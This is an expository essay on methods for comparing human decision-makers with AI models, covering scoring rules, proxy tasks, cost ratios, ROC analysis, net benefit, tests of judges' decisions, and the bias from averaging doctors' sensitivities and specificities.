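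A more serious problem is that people may not respond to a proper rule as the mathematics predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied the binarized scoring rule, which turns a score into a chance of winning a fixed prize so that a person's attitude to risk shouldn't affect their best report. Explaining the incentives made people report less truthfully, and they were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numbers. Their 2020 working paper reports error rates above 40% when participants had full information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended toward the middle of the scale.

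This can put people at a disadvantage against a model whose probabilities the evaluator reads directly. A participant who thinks a flight has a 25% chance of running late, but reports 40%, gets a worse expected Brier score than they would by reporting 25%. Under the flight payoffs, the evaluator would also record them as declining a flight they would have booked.

Simpler methods may work as well. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of experiments by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that theoretically sound payment rules don't always produce better data online than unpaid questions. Hullman and colleagues accept that participants can find scoring rules hard to interpret but still want researchers to provide one. A reasonable compromise is probably to tell participants that honest answers pay best, give the formula to those who want it, and include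 a few questions with known probabilities to check whether participants report those probabilities.

### Testing something other than the decision

Studies of AI explanations have often asked people to predict what the AI would decide, or to rate how much they trusted it, rather than to make decisions themselves. Researchers hoped the answers would show how well people decide with the AI's help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these answers do show that.

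Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each meal, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers for half of the meals with examples of similar meals, and for the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, other participants judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

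| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Performance on the proxy task didn't show that examples would help people catch the AI's errors. Preferences and trust both reversed between the tasks. People making the real decision preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, so a designer who went by their ratings would have chosen the explanation that helped them less in noticing the AI's errors. But people's overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two explanations, so examples had an advantage only when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and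 got the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as did most participants in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made people study the explanations more carefully than they otherwise would have. Eleven people are too few to confirm this, but *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues more generally that an experiment's design can bias its participants and change the apparent size of a prediction tool's effect.

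Buçinca and colleagues' own study fails Hullman and colleagues' test. The review codes it as giving participants too little information, paying them a flat amount and grading them by a different rule. The comparison between explanations still holds, because the same people saw both kinds in a balanced order. The study's criticism of its participants is weaker. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people followed the AI too readily to avoid mental effort, but avoiding effort was sensible when each participant received $5 for a task of about ten minutes, however well they did.

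### People at work don't get a full specification either

Few people at work receive a base rate and a table of payoffs. Doctors rely on experience and on goals that nobody has written down, so an experiment that spells everything out may only measure how well people solve puzzles. A clinical researcher who commented on Hullman's blog post wrote that the possible responses to a deteriorating patient range so widely, from hanging a bag of fluids to calling an emergency team, that they are nearly impossible to list. The right answer is also hard to establish, because a patient who responds to treatment never has the outcome that the model predicted.

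Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving information out doesn't recreate workplace conditions in the laboratory. Participants fill the gaps with guesses, which vary between people and differ from what the same people would believe and want at work, so there is no reason to expect their decisions to resemble real ones. Researchers can still use such studies to compare conditions. If they randomly assign people to work with or without an AI, and those with it are more accurate, they can conclude that the AI improved accuracy. But they can't say that the people without it decided badly, because that would judge them on a problem they were never shown. Researchers can also describe how people behave without grading them.

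Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid took this descriptive approach in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026). They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. Half of the people pictured were over 21, but they didn't tell participants that. They told about half of the participants how the AI had been trained and how often it was right, and told the rest nothing about the AI. On average, participants moved about 7 percentage points toward the recommendation, and they moved most when it contradicted a confident first answer. Both groups showed this pattern.

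Kovach and colleagues note that there is no single correct way to update on advice from an unknown process, so they model how people responded without marking the responses right or wrong. The groups behaved similarly, which suggests that describing the AI doesn't always change people's behavior much. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers whose participants knew too little, but it doesn't justify calling the participants' behavior a mistake.

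*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) compares ChatGPT with 382 people from four earlier experiments, who had to work out which of two cages a set of balls came from. The researchers can calculate the best answer, so they can mark people and the model against the same standard, but the task resembles very few jobs.

Hullman and colleagues' reply is most convincing when crowdworkers play judges or doctors, because they have no objective except the one researchers give them. Professionals deciding their own cases already have objectives and much relevant knowledge. For them, Hullman and colleagues suggest recording the person's own prediction before showing the AI's, and treating both as information available for the final decision. The evaluator still has to find out what the professional is trying to achieve. The clinical researcher's objection still holds when nobody can list the possible actions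 or establish what would have happened otherwise. But in those cases an evaluator has no sound basis for ranking the AI above the doctor either.

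## How can a metric be checked against the objective?

An evaluator who can list the possible decisions and outcomes can check a metric by working out how much harm each system's errors would cause, then seeing whether ranking the systems by harm gives a different order from the metric. Most of this calculation uses counts that studies already collect.

1. List the outcomes that matter to the people the decision serves, including any that the developers did not train the model to predict.
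2. Put a cost on each kind of error, or a range of costs if people disagree.
3. Set the model's threshold for those costs, using cases that are not in the test, and tell the human participants the same costs before they start.
4. Compute the expected loss of each system.
5. Report the range of costs over which each system does best.

Only the ratio between the two costs affects the ranking. Let k be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. In the running example, the person's 20 misses and 180 false alarms cost 20k + 180, and the model's 40 misses and 45 false alarms cost 40k + 45. The two totals are equal when

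20k + 180 = 40k + 45, which gives k = 135 ÷ 20 = 6.75.

The model does better below this break-even ratio, and the person does better above it. A hospital that considers a miss at least ten times as bad as a false alarm can choose between the model and the person without a more exact figure.

That break-even ratio applies only when the model's threshold is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.09, with the 15 misses and 200 false alarms assumed earlier, the model's total is 15k + 200, which is lower than the person's whenever k is above 4.

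| False alarms as bad as one miss (k) | Person | Model, threshold 0.5 | Model, threshold 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 85 | 215 |
| 5 | 280 | 245 | 275 |
| 10 | 380 | 445 | 350 |
| 20 | 580 | 845 | 500 |

If the hospital can choose the threshold, the person no longer does best at any ratio, because one of the two settings always does better.

To count a model's errors at a new threshold, an evaluator needs the model's score and the true outcome for every case, which a published table of errors doesn't provide. The evaluator also needs a separate set of cases for choosing the threshold, because a threshold chosen for doing best on the test cases will make the model look better than it is. The evaluator also needs the base rate where the hospital will use the model.

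### The cost ratio inside a familiar metric

Many metrics imply a value of k even when nobody has chosen one. Accuracy implies k = 1. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, implies that k equals the number of negative cases for each positive one, which is 9 in the running example. The person therefore scores higher on balanced accuracy (80%) than the model with its threshold at 0.5 (77.5%). If the disease became half as common, the implied k would rise to 19, even though a miss would harm a patient no more than before.

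In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object to confusing rarity with importance. They checked whether each of 32 measures gives the correct probabilities the best expected score, and whether it either measures only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. Only F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are truly positive and ignores true negatives, failed both tests.

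One case study used ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Adjusting its probabilities to match the observed outcomes more closely improved every measure that strictly rewards correct probabilities, but worsened accuracy and F1 at the recommended threshold.

### Lines of equal cost

A ROC plot shows the same trade-off as a slope. Its vertical axis is sensitivity and its horizontal axis is the false-positive rate, or one minus specificity. Moving up by u avoids u × positives misses, and moving right by d adds d × negatives false alarms. The two changes cancel out when

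u ÷ d = (negatives ÷ positives) × (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative).

All points on a line with this slope have the same expected cost. In the running example, the person's sensitivity is 0.20 higher than the model's and their false-positive rate is 0.15 higher, so the line through both points has a slope of 1.33. There are nine negatives for each positive, so the slope of an equal-cost line is 9/k. The two slopes are equal when k is 6.75, the same value as before.

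To find the cheapest system, an evaluator slides a line of the required slope down from the top left corner until it touches a system's point. Provost and Fawcett show in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that uncertain costs give a range of slopes. If negatives outnumber positives five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250, then the slope lies between 1/5 and 1/2. If the same system is cheapest throughout that range, the evaluator can choose it without more precise cost estimates.

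The points that such lines can touch form the convex hull, the outer boundary of the plot. A system below the hull never has the lowest expected loss, however the errors are weighted and whatever the base rate. The person in the running example is just below the line joining the model's two settings, and so below the hull.

One system is rarely best everywhere. Provost and Fawcett cite a study of six medical datasets in which no learning algorithm was best at all slopes, and in their own work with Ron Kohavi, only one of ten datasets had such an algorithm.

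### A dominance table with the ratio upside down

*The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, 1998) introduced the method behind dominance tables, which list the best system for each range of slopes. Merry and colleagues adapt the method by adding each human expert as a single point. The tables improve on comparing areas under curves because the reader can look up the best system for any combination of costs and base rate.

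Unfortunately, their worked example contains an error that changes its conclusions. It compares two models with 15 specialists at detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. With a base rate of 17.7% and equal costs, Merry and colleagues choose Model A and suggest running it at a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.60. The expected loss at that point is

0.177 × 0.07 + 0.823 × 0.40 = 0.342.

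At Specialist C's point, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.92, it is

0.177 × 0.25 + 0.823 × 0.08 = 0.110.

Model A's errors are therefore about three times as costly. Clearing every patient without looking at a photograph would lose only 0.177.

The cause is that Merry and colleagues inverted the base-rate ratio in their definition of the slope, using positives divided by negatives instead of negatives divided by positives. To find how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, they should have divided each slope by 4.65, the number of negatives per positive, but they multiplied by it. The table below corrects their ranges and restates them as the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss.

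| Best performer | Sensitivity, specificity | Slope | k, as published | k, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.93, 0.60 | below 0.31 | above 0.70 | above 15 |
| Specialist A | 0.89, 0.73 | 0.31–0.50 | 0.43–0.70 | 9.3–15 |
| Specialist B | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.50–1.14 | 0.19–0.43 | 4.1–9.3 |
| Specialist C | 0.75, 0.92 | 1.14–4.33 | 0.05–0.19 | 1.07–4.1 |
| Model B | about 0.62, 0.95 | above 4.33 | below 0.05 | below 1.07 |

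Merry and colleagues don't report Model B's operating point, so the one given here is estimated from the slope and predictive values in their table. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, Model B's expected loss is about 0.108, slightly lower than Specialist C's, so Model B is the best choice. If a miss is anywhere from slightly worse than a false alarm to 15 times as bad, one of the specialists is best. Someone relying on the published table would have chosen Model A throughout that range.

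The second half of the example is unfair to Model B instead. For patients referred after screening, Merry and colleagues assume a base rate of 41% and a false alarm five times as bad as a miss, and they prefer Specialist C. The correct slope is (0.59 ÷ 0.41) × 5, or about 7.2, which falls in the range where Model B is the better choice. If a miss counts as a loss of 1, the loss per patient is about 0.30 for Model B and about 0.34 for Specialist C.

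The method still works once the inverted ratio is corrected, but Merry and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet account for chance variation. Also, the three specialists in the table were the best of 15 on the cases used to pick them, so their results probably overstate their skill.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers often do the same calculation under the name of net benefit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give a formula that amounts to

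net benefit = (true positives ÷ all cases) − w × (false positives ÷ all cases),

where w is the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss, or 1/k. When k is 10, the person in the running example has a net benefit of 0.062. The model has 0.0555 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.065 at 0.09. A net benefit of 0.062 is as good as finding 62 positive cases in every 1,000 with no false alarms at all.

If a miss has a loss of 1, net benefit equals the base rate minus the expected loss, so the two measures always rank a given set of decisions in the same order. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of ratios between the loss from a false alarm and the loss from a miss, alongside the results of flagging everybody and flagging nobody. Comparing Model A with those two baselines would have revealed its problem immediately.

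The measures can differ in which threshold they use for the model. Net benefit uses the threshold that follows from how bad each error is, which is 10% when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Expected cost, as Van Calster and colleagues describe it, uses whichever threshold gives the lowest cost in the data, which for ADNEX was 6%. Net benefit therefore penalizes a model for poorly calibrated probabilities, while expected cost does not. Net benefit suits a hospital that will take the probabilities at face value, and expected cost suits one that can first adjust the threshold on its own patients.

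An evaluator can also plot a person's yes-or-no answers on a decision curve. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* treats a yes-or-no test as giving probabilities of 1 and 0. Treating a person's answers the same way puts the person at a disadvantage over much of the curve, because only the model's threshold changes with the error costs. To address this, the evaluator can ask the person for probabilities, repeat the task with different stated costs, or limit the claim to cost ratios near the one the person was using.

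### Matching the person's rate of positive decisions

An evaluator who has the model's scores can compare the model with the person without deciding how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The person in the running example flagged 260 of the 1,000 cases, so the evaluator has the model flag the 260 cases with the highest scores. Because both flag the same number of cases, if the model catches one more positive case than the person, it also raises one fewer false alarm. Whichever catches more positive cases is therefore better, however misses are weighed against false alarms, provided all misses are equally bad and so are all false alarms.

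The model's two settings give a rough idea of the result. At 0.5 it flags 105 cases, and at 0.09 it flags 285. Provost and Fawcett prove that choosing randomly between two settings for each case can reach any point on the line between them. A mixture that flags 260 cases would catch 81.5 positives on average, compared with the person's 80. With 100 positive cases, a difference of 1.5 could easily be due to chance.

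This comparison suits a clinic that has room for exactly 260 follow-up appointments. It is also fair to a person whose caution reflects a weighting of missed cases against false alarms that the evaluator doesn't know. But it takes the person's flagging rate as given, so it doesn't penalize a doctor who flags far too many patients. Economists have used the same approach to compare algorithms with bail judges at equal release rates.

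A result at one selection rate may not hold at others. Provost and Fawcett describe 100 cases, half of them positive, and two ranking methods. One puts 20 sure positives at the top and orders the rest at random. The other puts 20 sure negatives at the bottom and orders the rest at random. The first is better for choosing fewer than 50 cases, and the second is better for choosing more.

### Scoring the outcomes the model never saw

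All of these calculations depend on the label capturing what matters. An evaluator can test whether it does by scoring the same decisions on other outcomes. In the earlier variation on the running example, 80 of the person's 180 false alarms had a second disease, and the model had flagged only 5 of those 80 patients. If both diseases count equally, the person has 20 misses and 100 false alarms, and the model has 115 misses and 40 false alarms. The break-even ratio falls from 6.75 to 0.63, so the person now does better unless a false alarm is considerably worse than a miss.

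The evaluator should choose the extra outcomes before looking at the results, since a long enough list will probably contain one that favors the person and another that favors the algorithm. Outcomes may also need different weights, because missing an aggressive tumor is worse than missing a slow-growing one. Provost and Fawcett suggest counting a case several times, in proportion to how serious an error on it would be.

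Decisions can also change the outcomes used to judge them. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep predicting well after a hospital adopts it and still harm patients. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients may do badly as a result, which makes the forecast look right. A score based only on predictive accuracy would count this in the model's favor, so the list of outcomes should include how patients fare under each system.

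### Could any preferences explain the decisions?

Sometimes nobody knows what costs the person assigned to the two kinds of error. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, offers a test of whether any costs in a broad class could explain a set of decisions. The test allows the person to have private information and the costs to vary with certain characteristics of the case, such as a defendant's race and age. It assumes that other characteristics, such as past missed court dates, affect only the person's estimate of the risk.

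Under those assumptions, a judge who weighs costs and risks correctly will release defendants below some level of risk and detain those above it. The level can differ by race and age but not by past record. So among defendants of the same race and age, no released group should miss court more often than a detained group would have if released. If one does, the judge has ranked the groups wrongly, and no cost ratio or private information can explain it.

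Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done, so Rambachan uses the fact that New York City assigns judges to cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of a group, and 18% of the whole group are released and miss court. Even if the other 10% would all have missed court, the group's rate of missing court is at most 28%. A stricter judge sees similar defendants and detains 40% of them, and 12% of the group are released and miss court. At most 16% of the group (28% minus 12%) can then be detained defendants who would have missed court, which is 40% of those detained. If the same judge releases another group, of the same race and age, that misses court 45% of the time, the judge fails the test, because the released group was more likely to miss court than the detained defendants.

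Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, each with at least 5,000. After correcting for multiple tests, between 5 and 8 judges failed, depending on which characteristics could affect their preferences. These judges responded too little to the difference between defendants with very low and very high risk. The results were similar when Rambachan counted rearrests as well as missed court dates.

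The test resolves uncertainty in the human's favor, so passing it is weak evidence of good judgment. It cannot detect a mistake if preferences may depend on every recorded characteristic, or if no limit is assumed on the rate at which detained defendants would have missed court. Failing the test shows a mistake only if the assumptions about preferences are right. For example, a judge who releases people with jobs because detention would harm them more could fail a test that assumes employment affects only risk. Rambachan suggests repeating the test under different assumptions, and notes that the law may determine which characteristics should not affect preferences.

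### Who should set the costs?

The people who bear the consequences of errors, or answer for them, should decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other, not whoever built the model. In medicine, Vickers and colleagues expect the doctor to set this ratio after talking to the patient. A patient with young children may be very worried about missing a cancer, while an older patient may care more about avoiding an invasive biopsy. They suggest asking doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one high-grade prostate cancer. An answer of no more than ten implies a risk threshold of 10%, which treats missing such a cancer as nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. In bail decisions, detention harms the defendant and crime harms the public, so neither can reasonably set the ratio alone.

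Vickers and colleagues argue persuasively that if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, nobody can use the model to make a decision. They are replying to people who object that they can't put a number on such things, but a rough range is often enough.

That range can be wide. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds from 5% to 40% for advanced ovarian surgery. A 5% threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 40% threshold implies that it is 1.5 times as bad. ADNEX did better than operating on everybody or nobody across the whole range, so it was useful by that standard whichever clinician's threshold was right. In the running example, the break-even ratio of 6.75 would fall within this range, so the clinicians would disagree about whether the person or the model with its threshold at 0.5 was better.

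Averaging the clinicians' answers wouldn't settle it, because the result depends on which way the ratio is stated. Their answers of 19 and 1.5 average 10.25, which favors the person. If they had instead stated how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, the same judgments would have been 1/19 and 2/3, which average 0.36. That makes a miss 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm and favors the model.

It is better to fix the range of reasonable thresholds before seeing the results and then report the winner in each part of it. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but limits its conclusions to a preset range of 5% to 30%. If the winner changes within the range, a hospital may be able to use different thresholds for patients with different preferences.

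A court can look for a policy that does well at every reasonable cost ratio, since it can't let each defendant choose one. Rambachan found that letting an algorithm make every decision in place of the judges who failed the test could help or hurt, depending on the cost of an unnecessary detention. Letting it decide only for defendants with very low or very high predicted risk did at least as well as the judges at every cost considered, even under the least favorable assumptions about the missing outcomes.

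## Why does averaging experts make them look worse?

The running example has one person, but most medical studies test several doctors, called readers, and usually summarize their performance by averaging their sensitivities and specificities. If the readers use different thresholds, this average makes them look less skilled than they are. A model can even beat the average while performing worse than every individual reader.

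Suppose Reader A flags few patients and Reader B flags many, but both are on the same ROC curve, where sensitivity is the square root of the false-positive rate. The model has a slightly lower curve, where sensitivity is the false-positive rate raised to the power 0.6.

| | False-positive rate | Readers' sensitivity | Model's sensitivity at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.145 |
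| Reader B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.765 |
| Average of A and B | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.523 |

Each reader catches more positive cases than the model does at the same false-positive rate. But the readers' average falls below the model's curve, so an evaluator who plotted only the average might report that the model outperforms the average reader.

This happens because the readers' curve is concave, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then flattens. A reader who lowers their threshold flags the likeliest remaining cases first, so each further false alarm brings in fewer true positives. A straight line between two points on such a curve runs below it, and the average of the two points is the middle of that line. Either reader could have caught 58.3% of positive cases at a false-positive rate of 0.34, so the average understates their skill by 8.3 percentage points. The general result is Jensen's inequality.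 If g is a concave curve and f is a reader's false-positive rate, then

average of g(f) ≤ g(average of f).

The size of the error depends on how far apart the readers are. If their false-positive rates were 0.25 and 0.36, their average sensitivity would be 0.55, only 0.2 points below the curve, and the comparison would correctly rank them above the model.

Medical statisticians have known about the problem for decades. In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) quote guidelines from 1994 warning that averaging sensitivity and specificity separately generally underestimates a test's accuracy. They also cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI reported such averages or metrics derived from them.

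An evaluator can fix this by comparing the model with each reader at that reader's own false-positive rate, then averaging the differences. Reader A leads the model by 5.5 points and Reader B by 3.5, so the readers lead by 4.5 points on average. This requires the model's scores, but no assumption about the shape of the readers' curve. A small bias remains, this time in the readers' favor, because chance errors in their measured false-positive rates spread the comparison points along the model's curve. That curve is also concave, so the model's average sensitivity comes out slightly too low.

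### Fitting one curve through many readers

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend a method from meta-analysis. Researchers who combine studies of a diagnostic test have the same difficulty, because each study gives one operating point and the studies may use different thresholds. They fit a summary ROC curve, which describes how sensitivity and specificity trade off across the studies. An evaluator can do the same for a group of readers by treating each one as a small study.

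The evaluator starts with a two-by-two table for each reader and assumes a family of curves. In the family that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used,

sensitivity = (false-positive rate)^θ.

A lower θ means greater skill, and the AUC is 1/(1 + θ). Readers A and B both have a θ of 0.5, which gives an AUC of 0.667, while the model's θ of 0.6 gives 0.625. Real readers rarely fall on exactly the same curve, so the software estimates the average θ and how much θ varies between readers, accounting for how many cases each reader judged.

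The method also gives a more realistic margin of error. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer note that studies reporting plain averages almost always calculate this margin from the number of cases, without accounting for the number of readers. When a study has fewer than ten readers, much of the uncertainty comes from which readers were chosen.

They applied the method to several well-known studies. The models are now historical, so the results matter for what they show about the method.

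| Task | Readers | Model's AUC | Readers' summary AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Knee injuries on MRI | Radiologists and orthopedic surgeons | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937–0.969) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays (CheXNet) | 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66–0.83) |

In the skin cancer study, the model looked better than the dermatologists because their average fell below its curve. A summary curve of the dermatologists' results puts them above the model instead. Judged against the shape of that summary curve, only four of the 22 dermatologists did worse than their supposed average.

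In the CheXNet study, by contrast, averaging did the radiologists little harm, because their average was close to their summary curve. But the original researchers reported that the model's F1 score was significantly higher than the radiologists' average, based on only four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia. The interval for the radiologists' AUC easily includes the model's 0.77. CheXNet may still have been better than the radiologists, but the study was too small to show it.

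### How far to trust a summary curve

The re-analyses probably contain small errors, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated each reader's results by eye from published plots for most of the studies. They had raw data, supplied by the researchers, for only one study, in which 301 people classified skin lesions. The average points fell well below the summary curves in that study too.

A more basic weakness is that the shape of the curve is an assumption. In another common family of curves, the odds of flagging an ill patient are a fixed multiple of the odds of flagging a healthy one. That multiple is 6 for Reader A and 2.25 for Reader B, so two readers who are equally skilled under the first assumption are unequal under the second. A summary curve that averaged the two multiples (on the usual logarithmic scale) would have an AUC of about 0.71 instead of 0.67. At a false-positive rate of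 0.34, it would also put the readers' sensitivity at 65%, although the true figure in this example is 58%. The difference in AUC is larger than the gap between the dermatologists and the skin cancer model.

More flexible models reduce this risk. *Introduction to dtametaTMB*, a guide to software for combining diagnostic studies, describes a model with separate parameters for accuracy, threshold and the shape of the curve. Accuracy and threshold vary from study to study, or from reader to reader if an evaluator applies the model to readers. The summary curve shows what happens when the threshold changes and accuracy stays at its average. But a handful of readers provides too little data to estimate that many parameters reliably.

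The AUC also covers false-positive rates at which nobody works. If no reader flags more than 30% of healthy patients, the part of the readers' AUC over the other 70% of the horizontal axis comes entirely from the assumed formula. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, had to extrapolate even further because the data from Swedish breast cancer screening gave them only one point for the radiologists, with a sensitivity of 0.66 and a false-positive rate of 0.11. To draw a curve through it, they assumed that the radiologists' scores had the same ratio of mean to spread as the AI's. This gave the radiologists an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.91 for the AI. The point is solid evidence, but much of the 0.85 comes from the assumption. It is safer to compare the curves only over the range where the readers work.

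In a blog post also titled *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner acknowledges that some simulations suggest summary curves still underestimate performance. He also notes that because all the readers in a study usually judge the same cases, the method understates how much the results could change with different cases. He still considers it much better than plain averaging, which seems right for readers with widely different thresholds. A sensible check is to fit two families of curves and see whether the ranking changes.

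If readers report their confidence in each diagnosis, the evaluator can instead average their individual ROC curves. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of this kind in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*. According to Oakden-Rayner, all 51 studies used confidence scores, 31 of them for tasks in which doctors don't normally give any. He objects that doctors given an unfamiliar scale tend to pick its extremes, so their scores hold little more information than a yes or no. Confidence scores therefore work best where they are part of ordinary practice, as in mammography.

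### Testing doctors one at a time

Instead of summarizing the readers, we can compare each one with the model separately, as dominance tables do. Feng, Hong and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2024), using data from free health checks for Chinese couples planning a pregnancy. Doctors judged whether each pregnancy would be risky, and the data record whether the birth was normal. About 5% of births were abnormal. Feng and colleagues trained a model on the same records and compared it with 584 doctors who had each seen more than 300 couples.

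The doctors' thresholds varied so widely that some flagged almost everybody and others almost nobody. Their false-positive rates averaged 0.236, with a standard deviation of 0.230. A plain average is most misleading about skill when thresholds vary this much.

Comparing doctors individually removes that problem but creates another, because each doctor has few cases. The median doctor had about 400 in the data Feng and colleagues used for this comparison. At a base rate of 5%, only about 20 of those would be abnormal births. A doctor who caught 30% of them could easily have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Many doctors would fall below the model's curve by bad luck alone.

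Feng and colleagues therefore calculated a range of plausible values for each doctor's true error rates. They counted the model as better only if a single point on its curve had both higher sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate than at least 95% of those values. At this 95% credible level, the model outperformed 269 of the doctors, or 46.1%. Under a more conservative statistical method, it outperformed 175.

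In a separate set of cases, they then replaced the 269 doctors' decisions with the model's and kept the other doctors' decisions. Across all cases, sensitivity rose from 22.6% to 33.2%, and the false-positive rate fell from 20.7% to 18.6%. Feng and colleagues report these changes relative to the doctors' original rates, as a 46.6% increase and a 10.1% reduction. The combined system still missed two-thirds of abnormal births.

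The 46.1% figure doesn't mean that the remaining doctors were as good as the model. When Feng and colleagues reversed the default and kept only doctors who were clearly better than the model, just six or seven of the 584 qualified, depending on the criterion. For more than half of the doctors, the evidence was inconclusive, so the default decided whether they kept their role. Doctors who had seen more patients were also more likely to be replaced, probably because their weaknesses were easier to establish. A hospital that used this test would tend to keep inexperienced doctors until they had made enough decisions for any weaknesses to show.

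The study also shows that averaging penalizes algorithms in the same way as people. Feng and colleagues replaced every doctor with the model, setting a different threshold for each doctor replaced. Averaging over those thresholds put the combined result below the model's own ROC curve.

Testing doctors individually doesn't entirely remove the effect. If a doctor's threshold varies from patient to patient, their overall result averages several points on a curve and falls below it. Feng and colleagues assume that each doctor applies the same threshold to everyone. They show that without this assumption, a doctor with perfect information could end up at any point below the model's curve by weighing errors differently for different patients. A doctor with excellent judgment could therefore get a low result, a problem that Rambachan also faced with bail judges.

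They found no strong evidence that doctors who flagged more people saw riskier patients. This makes it less likely that differences in patients explain the thresholds, but it can't show that each doctor's threshold was constant.

### What the plain average gets right

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer call separate averaging methodologically flawed. That is too sweeping, because the average is the right number for some decisions. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that a miss is as bad as k false alarms. The total cost of a decision system is then

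100k × (1 − sensitivity) + 900 × (false-positive rate).

This formula is linear in the two error rates, so the average of the readers' costs equals the cost at their average point. If a clinic randomly assigns 500 patients each to Readers A and B, Reader A will miss 40 cases and raise 18 false alarms, and Reader B will miss 10 and raise 288. Their combined 50 missed cases and 306 false alarms equal the totals for a single reader who sees all 1,000 patients with the average sensitivity of 0.50 and the average false-positive rate of 0.34.

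| How the clinic decides | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readers A and B, at their own thresholds | 50 | 306 |
| Model, at a false-positive rate of 0.34 | 48 | 306 |
| Readers A and B, both at a false-positive rate of 0.34 | 42 | 306 |

A patient at this clinic could get any of the readers and would be slightly better off with the model, as the plain average correctly predicts. This doesn't mean the model is better at telling ill patients from healthy ones, because the readers would outperform it if they agreed on a threshold. The average measures the service as it currently runs, including the harm done by inconsistency between readers, so a summary curve or a matched comparison is a better measure of the readers' skill.

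Whether the average is fair therefore depends on what the evaluator concludes from it. A hospital can use it to choose between its present service and the model, but a researcher can't use it to show that the model reads scans better than doctors do. The hospital should also consider training its readers toward a common threshold, although that may be hard.

The argument for the average depends on every error of the same kind being equally bad. At this base rate, Reader A's threshold is best if a miss is as bad as 3.6 false alarms, and Reader B's is best if a miss is as bad as 14.4. When each reader is judged by their own ratio, both do better than the model does at any threshold. If the clinic has one correct ratio, at least one reader is using the wrong threshold, and it is fair to count that against the service. If the readers differ because their patients want different things, the average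 penalizes them for rightly taking those wishes into account.

Random assignment matters too, because if high-risk patients usually go to Reader B, the clinic's real error rates will differ from the simple average. If one reader sees most of the patients, that reader's results should count for more in the average.

The argument applies to accuracy, which is also linear in the two error rates once the base rate is fixed, but it does not apply to F1. Reader A's F1 is 0.26 and Reader B's is 0.21, which average to 0.23, while the F1 of the clinic as a whole is 0.22. The average F1 that CheXNet reported therefore measures neither the radiologists' skill nor the results of a service in which they share the patients.

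### Recent studies still average

Researchers were still reporting plain averages in 2025 and 2026. How much this matters varies from study to study.

In *Artificial intelligence for ultrasound-based differentiation of soft tissue liposarcoma from benign masses* (2026), two specialists have an average sensitivity of 0.82 and an average specificity of 1.00, compared with 0.96 and 0.97 for the AI. Averaging does almost no harm here because the specialists performed nearly identically. One found 20 of the 25 cancers with no false alarms, and the other found 21 with one false alarm. The small number of cancers and readers is a bigger concern.

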